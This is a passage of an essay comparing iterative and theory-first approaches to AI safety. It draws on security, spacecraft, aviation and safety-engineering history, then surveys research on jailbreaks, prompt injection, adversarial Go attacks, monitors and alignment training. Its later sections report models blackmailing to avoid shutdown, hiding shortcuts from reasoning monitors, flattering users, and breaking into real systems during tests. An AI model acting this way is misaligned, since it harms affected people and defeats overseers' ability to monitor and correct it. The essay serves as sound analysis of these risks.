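Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued in an essay called "AI Is Easy to Control" that AI has only about a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Steven Byrnes quotes their argument at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Parents can shape a child's brain only from outside, with rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most children turn out reasonably well. AI developers have much more control because they can see and change every weight in a model. They train it by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that improves the model's score. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, Pope and Belrose argue, gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that raises the score. Developers can also repeat an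 experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time.

The claim about secret plans holds only if scheming makes the AI perform worse in training. If Christiano is right that sufficiently capable AIs would perform well whatever their motives, gradient descent would do little to remove bad motives.

Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), after what he admitted was only a skim. He said there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding how it works inside. He expects researchers to close the gap eventually, but he thinks this understanding will help them make AI more capable before it helps them align it. He also distrusts first theories. Newton's mechanics had enormous evidence behind it but still failed at very high energies, and people survived to correct it.

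Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. He and Belrose had called AIs "white boxes" because developers can optimize them directly, which gives developers more control even if they don't understand how the system works. The correction is fair, since training does work that way. But gradient descent can only improve a score that somebody knows how to compute, and nobody knows how to compute one for whether an AI is deceiving us, which is where interpretability would help most.

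They also disagreed about Soares's analogy with evolution, which Pope thinks is worthless. Evolution shaped the human genome, which sets up a brain's learning process, but each person learns their tastes and values afresh. People who like ice cream grew up in a world that contains it and found it rewarding, so they are new learners with new training and don't show how an already trained mind behaves in a new environment. Pope developed this into an essay against the sharp left turn, which won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His argument weakens the analogy considerably, but it leaves open how far an AI's good behavior will extend beyond its training.

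Byrnes accepted that developers can inspect and adjust every weight. His main objection was that the essay treats properties of today's language models as properties of all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to keep learning while they work, as people do. Such an AI would be slightly different after reading the morning paper, which would cast doubt on any earlier experiment. Belrose answered that developers can let an AI keep learning during experiments and watch what happens. Byrnes also thought that an easy technical solution wouldn't be enough by itself, since some people would fail to use it.

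### What security professionals say

Security professionals disagree about the comparison. One of them, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000 and writes as elspood, supports it in *Security Mindset* (2022), an essay on the lessons of software failures. Every year elspood told one client that its website let attackers plant their own code in pages that other people would view. Every year the client showed what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia and added a filter against the latest example. A proper fix would have encoded the text so that browsers never treated it as code.

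Elspood says that the software industry had to see many wrong fixes before people understood the right one, and recommends collecting examples of failure well past the point where it seems useful. This supports iteration, though elspood doubts that AI will allow enough of it. Elspood found lasting solutions for only about 80% of types of web vulnerability, often by taking dangerous tools away from programmers, and doubts that AI researchers would accept such limits. The best predictor of how many security defects a company had was how strongly its leaders supported security work. Elspood thinks alignment is probably several orders of magnitude harder than software security, which nobody has solved either.

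A former security consultant commenting under MIRI's 2017 dialogue criticized the usual way of handling passwords, even with the hashing that Yudkowsky used as his example of deep security. Hashing removes one assumption but leaves several others in place. The user still sends the password itself to the website, so a thief can get it with a fake login page or a bug that leaks the server's memory. Cryptographers already had better protocols, in which users prove they know the password without sending it, but hardly any website used them.

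Another commenter, who had just taken a security course, doubted that deep security is a separate talent, because the exam scores had a single peak and a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. He had also worked at companies that lacked even ordinary paranoia. One suffered an attack because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe one, a mistake that a simple search of the code would have found. A third commenter passed on a friend's correction to the dialogue's account of OpenBSD. The friend said that the system sometimes crashes on purpose because continuing to run would be more dangerous.

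Some professionals also find the alarm exaggerated. In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous security writer lc recommended the field's custom of ignoring a claimed vulnerability until somebody demonstrates it. People who make vague predictions of disaster look wise when one eventually happens, and nobody counts the systems that kept working. The custom suits software, where a demonstration usually takes little effort. Nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover in the same way, although researchers can demonstrate parts of one.

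In *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), the security researcher Thomas Dullien calls fears of a sudden AI takeover hysteria. He bases his argument on the need for slow physical experiments rather than on computer security. He thinks nobody, however intelligent, can invent powerful technology without them. He once tried, with another mathematician and a pair of pliers, to bend a coin so that it would land on one side 52% of the time, and found even this very hard. He also argues that every move in a conflict carries some risk, so a hostile AI would expose itself and people would have several chances to respond. His argument is a good objection to Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios, but a weaker one to scenarios in which people have already put the AI to work in laboratories and factories.

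### Two lost spacecraft

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses two NASA missions to show how engineers can lose the ability to correct their mistakes. One was Viking 1, a lander designed to work on Mars for 90 days that was still working after more than six years. In November 1982, controllers sent it new software to manage its aging battery. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to aim its antenna, and NASA never heard from it again. The lander had been communicating directly with Earth, not through an orbiter as Yudkowsky says, and NASA had shut down the last Viking orbiter in 1980. His point still holds, since one mistake destroyed the means of correcting it. He compares remote updates to an airplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. The Viking failure is where the resemblance to AI is closest, since alignment researchers also worry about a model that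 interferes with the people trying to retrain it.

NASA lost Mars Observer on August 21, 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers had switched off its transmitter to protect it while the spacecraft pressurized its fuel tanks, so they had no data from the moment of failure, and NASA's investigators could name only a most probable cause. Oxidizer had probably seeped through valves into cold tubing during the eleven-month flight. When the tanks were pressurized, the oxidizer mixed with the fuel and burst the tubing. Yudkowsky places the explosion slightly later, when the engine restarted. The investigators also criticized the mission's reliance on equipment from satellites in Earth orbit, which don't normally wait eleven months before pressurizing their tanks. This example of distribution shift supports Yudkowsky's argument, because ground tests and knowledge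 of the physics hadn't been enough when nobody had tested that equipment under the conditions that mattered.

However, Yudkowsky picked these two missions because they failed, so they aren't evidence of how often careful engineers fail. He acknowledges that such probes succeed more often than not. Viking 1 lasted about 25 times as long as planned. In 2024, NASA engineers repaired Voyager 1 from 15 billion miles away by moving software out of a broken memory chip. Estimating the failure rate would require counting every mission and every remote update.

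NASA's next attempt supports both sides. Mars Global Surveyor carried copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments, reached Mars in 1997 and worked there for nine years. NASA then lost it too, after controllers had written commands to the wrong memory addresses. One effect was that its antenna pointed the wrong way in an emergency. NASA had made much the same kind of mistake 24 years earlier with Viking 1.

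Even a complete count would carry over to AI only loosely. An AI might look for gaps in its engineers' plans, which a probe can't do, but developers can also run an AI millions of times before anyone depends on it. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that engineers begin a space probe with a design that should work according to established science, and all their testing and worrying goes into making it work in practice. The same engineers would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops aging, because nobody has an adequate theory of what a finished one would look like. He thinks superintelligence is much closer to the virus than to the probe.

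### Jet engines and airliners

LeCun drew his comparison with aviation in a 2023 interview with TIME, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over as soon as someone switched it on. He said this was like planning in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without any testing, and hope it doesn't blow up. "It took decades for airliners to become super safe", he said, and it required detailed engineering that outsiders wouldn't understand. TIME added a note that thousands of passengers had also died in the process.

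Yann LeCun has used several versions of the turbojet comparison. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes him as saying it would have been pointless to ask how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he sets the comparison in 1920 and says he expects AI safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement".

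The history of the first jet airliner, the British Comet, partly supports him. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its fleet, engineers fixed everything they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. The authorities then withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split from metal fatigue. The manufacturer had tested for fatigue before, and its test section had survived about 18,000 cycles, while the Comet near Elba had made only 1,290 flights. The manufacturer had overloaded the same section in an earlier test, which had strengthened the metal and hidden the weakness.

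Engineers found the cause of the Comet's failure even though their first fixes hadn't worked and a reassuring test had proved misleading. They could do so because the failure killed dozens of people but left others alive to investigate. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a failure with superintelligence to leave anyone who could investigate. Iteration in aviation also included stopping, and a redesigned Comet didn't carry airline passengers until 1958.

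Aviation also depends heavily on theory, as certification shows. For large airliners, regulators generally want each type of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't show this by testing, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation requires good reasons to believe that the failures are independent and that engineers understand what each part does.

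Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model. Byrnes gives the example of an airplane that pitches to the left in unusually thin air, which its designers could probably explain fairly quickly. If a language model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana", a satisfying explanation might take decades.

LeCun is an unusual defender of learning by building because he doesn't expect to make today's models safe by patching them. He told TIME that he would hard-wire an AI's objectives so that, by construction, it couldn't produce an output that broke its guardrails. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him asking for systems that are safe "by design" and not by fine-tuning. By April 2026 he was executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, and he warned in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. His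 approach is closer to Yudkowsky's deep security than to RLHF, but the two men disagree about how hard the guardrails are to write. LeCun thinks the job resembles writing laws for people. He seems to intend this comparison to be reassuring, but people often find loopholes in laws.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, shares LeCun's skepticism, and the two spoke against a proposed six-month pause in AI development in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. But Ng's argument is that the case for danger is weak. He wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023) that when he asked worried people how AI could cause extinction, their answers were vague and came down to "it could happen". He said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to destroy us. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, for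 a US Senate forum, he compared AI to electricity because it has so many uses, and argued for regulating those uses rather than the technology. He also reported in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that he had tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone and failed. His complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss than this test, which was a joke with a serious point, because GPT-4 couldn't have killed everyone whatever its values were.

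### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that many accidents happen even though every part works as specified. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs, their sensors probably gave a brief false signal, as engineers knew they might. The software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The sensors and the software each met their requirements, but nobody had required the software to ignore the early signal.

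Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst using her method lists the losses to prevent and maps who controls what, from regulators and managers down to software. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too soon. The analyst then looks for possible causes of these errors, such as a controller relying on a wrong model of the system, and adds constraints to prevent them. An AI company could apply the same method to its monitors and release decisions. It might find, for instance, that a monitor works as designed but the engineers who rely on it wrongly believe it covers a newly added tool.

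Leveson agrees with Yudkowsky that safety must be designed in from the start and that a record without accidents proves little. But most of the accidents she studies involve no adversary, and her remedies involve managers, operators and feedback from a working system. She would also object to a developer who fixes the latest failure but not the management that allowed it. An AI that deliberately deceived its controllers would be hard to handle with her method, which depends on people getting truthful information about what they control.

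Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has also worked on nuclear systems, thinks AI developers often use the word "safety" too loosely. In a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, she argued that a system aligned with its developers' intentions isn't necessarily safe, since people can intend something harmful or overlook a hazard. She wants every safety claim to be tied to a defined use, like the "operational design domain" of a self-driving vehicle, which might limit it to certain roads, speeds and weather. An engineer can list the hazards within those limits and collect evidence about each one. Without such limits, nobody can say what evidence would be enough, so she doesn't accept blanket claims that a general-purpose model is safe.

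Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer whose early work led to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, makes much the same point in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, saying that what counts as safe depends on the application. Ng also wants to focus on uses, but Khlaaf's demand is much less convenient for AI companies because it requires the developer to state the use and produce the evidence. Her demand doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that leaves its intended domain altogether, since a list of approved uses won't stop it from doing so. Still, a developer who had to name the domain would at least have to explain what keeps the AI inside it.

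Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, combines much of this with a concern about extinction. He treats AI and the institutions around it as a complex system, whose parts affect one another and which can behave in ways nobody could predict by studying the parts separately. In a 2022 paper with Mantas Mazeika, he borrowed a rough formula from disaster planning, in which risk depends on a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Researchers can work on any of the three, by making a model less likely to seek power, giving it less access to important systems, or strengthening the defenses of whatever it might attack. He also emphasizes safety culture and competition between companies, which no training method will fix.

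Like Yudkowsky, Hendrycks wants attention to safety early, and he cites an old estimate that about three-quarters of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. But he doesn't expect anyone to design a safe AI from first principles. He likes the systems writer John Gall's rule that complex systems that work have grown out of simpler systems that worked, which is a reason to practice on today's models. In his account of complex systems, he also warns that a larger system may behave in ways that the smaller one never did.

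## What attacks, training fixes and released models have shown

Researchers have been attacking, repairing and releasing neural networks for more than a decade, and the results are more direct evidence about AI than any comparison with jets or spacecraft. The oldest results concern adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, which took researchers by surprise. In 2014, researchers at Google imperceptibly changed a photo of a panda that a network had classified correctly, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Language models can be attacked with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks both exploit the gap between a model's average-case and worst-case performance.

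### Attacks on Go programs and language models

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, shows how wide that gap can be. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), they reported that this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo wrongly treated a large group of stones as safe, not by playing Go well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other top Go programs, although nobody had trained it against them.

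KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that fix and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of the fixes stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won more than three-quarters of their games against each repaired program, mostly with variations on the original trick. This is discouraging for iterative engineering because the researchers knew about the failure, could reproduce it at will, and were working on a game with fixed rules. Still, hardly any of KataGo's ordinary opponents would ever have noticed the problem.

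Defenses for language models have done no better against attackers who study them first. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but had often tested their defenses on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Pope's claim that attackers soon adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of attacks looks right, so a low failure rate on old attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop new ones.

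Classifiers, separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, have held up better. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of them on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by only about 0.4 percentage points, though the classifiers increased the computing needed by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to break them, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

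Anthropic has since tried to automate the attackers' side. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the holes they find. It reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal, after a comparison on its biological weapons classifiers. This is iterative engineering with an adversary built in, and it lets a developer find holes before an enemy does, though it doesn't show how many are left.

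In a successful jailbreak, the attacker supplies the goal, so the jailbreak doesn't show that the model has bad goals of its own. But developers increasingly rely on AIs to monitor other AIs, and if people can jailbreak a monitor, another AI may be able to as well.

### Training fixes

Misbehavior that no outsider asks for is closer to the central problem of alignment. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment", harmful behavior that an AI chooses while acting on its own to reach a goal.

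Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was worried enough by the models of early 2025 to write an internal memo about them, but by January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards had reduced agentic misalignment to "essentially 0", beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude models also did better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Leike considers these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. One worry is that models behave well because they recognize a test. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved.

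Leike also wrote that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. He called aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem. He plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then let it work on that problem. One reader replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

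Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail repeatedly and learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

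The first of Leike's zeros was less impressive than it sounds. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explained in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas resembling the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail afterwards, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the older Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

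| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 dilemmas like the test, in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A set of those nearly three times as large | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which an AI advises people on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row matters most because the advice looks unlike the test. The AI has no tools and faces no dilemma itself, yet training on this advice worked as well as training on a set of test-like cases 28 times larger. It also produced the best overall score on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and without those revisions the rate was 19%. Training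 on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

This is good evidence that alignment can carry over to new situations, at least from giving advice to taking action. However, the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and the researchers don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also say their audits can't rule out that Claude would choose a catastrophic action in some situation. Soon after, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described other failures, in which newer models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers.

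Developers can now automate part of this cycle of finding and fixing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working alone, found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it was given, without making the models less capable. Anthropic judged the fixes by the same benchmark scores Claude was trying to raise, so Kutasov and colleagues' warning applies here too.

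Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, thinks the problems fixed so far have been the easy ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he pointed out that the misaligned models researchers have caught wrote their bad reasoning down where anyone could read it. He is most worried about training AIs to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a profitable business. This training would reward gathering money and influence, and an AI that had come to want these for itself would have a reason to fake good behavior. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of this causing a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. He thinks today's models are pretty well aligned, and he wants researchers to deliberately create the harder problems in models they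 can study.

At Google, one fix hid the problem it was meant to solve. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. For this reason, Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident is a clear example of what Yudkowsky fears from patching, since the model learned to stop showing the symptom that training was meant to remove. But Google noticed, and other developers can now avoid the same mistake.

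### Learning from released models

OpenAI has made the most explicit case for learning from release. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called the company's method "iterative" and "empirical", and *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explained why. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to deserve. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

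The following month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days and promised to add such tests. Iterative deployment worked much as intended in this case because users could see the flattery and OpenAI could restore the old version.

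Critics objected to OpenAI's account of GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, said it had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He also worried that OpenAI would come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that OpenAI would be in serious trouble if it concluded that its caution had been silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to be careful before it knew.

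OpenAI's statement allowed for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only its outputs. By September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted further precautions. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) still described large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and still wanted to work on alignment iteratively, with an automated AI researcher. But he said OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed, and he called for safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He didn't say what standard a model should meet.

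Pachocki's main worry was how to check whether alignment training has worked. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning and, for much the same reason as Google, tries not to train that reasoning directly. He reported that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

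Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gave a more hopeful assessment in March 2026. More capable models have also been better aligned, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), but the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Nobody has fully solved jailbreaks, dishonesty or reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). He thinks the best news is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use them to monitor one another. If models began to scheme or collude, it would be hard even to measure how well aligned they were. He disagrees with those who think AI can now take over alignment research and expects progress to take many more rounds of experiments.

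Commenters objected that Barak was describing observed rather than actual alignment, because developers keep training until the misalignment they can see is gone, and the model will then look aligned whether or not it is. Barak replied that tests and monitoring miss things but aren't useless, so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited. Both points seem right. The Google accident shows that training can widen the gap, and the separate audits in "Teaching Claude Why" show that researchers can sometimes measure it. Barak's reply depends on developers keeping some tests they don't train against, and on those tests resembling the situations that matter.

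### Four break-ins during testing

In 2026, Anthropic's tests failed to resemble those situations. In July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations. It found a fourth in August. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to get into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

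In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name matched the fictional target's. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized its surroundings were real. This may have been luck, since it usually kept going when researchers reran it from earlier points.

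Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after adding evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

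The test environment was assumed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had been. The company had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, so safety depended heavily on that assumption. Coral would have asked how anyone knew it was true. But a misconfiguration can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorized actions.

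A low average rate can also hide a high rate in particular circumstances. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that it reviewed. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the same model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected this because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted limits.

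Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, the same mistake the model had made. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

Iterative engineering produced results afterwards. Anthropic added tests for this kind of situation and tightened its requirements for outside testers. It also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in the simulation about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still worrying, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior. Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models, which supports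 the idea that weaker systems give useful warnings, but it hadn't foreseen how severe the consequences could be.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, took a more pessimistic view. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic reading of "Teaching Claude Why", although the two are compatible if training can generalize well but does not yet do so dependably. Nobody can reliably predict whether a given training method will generalize well.

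Lindsey's team has therefore moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Like Pachocki, he expects reading a model's written reasoning to become less useful, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this work, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
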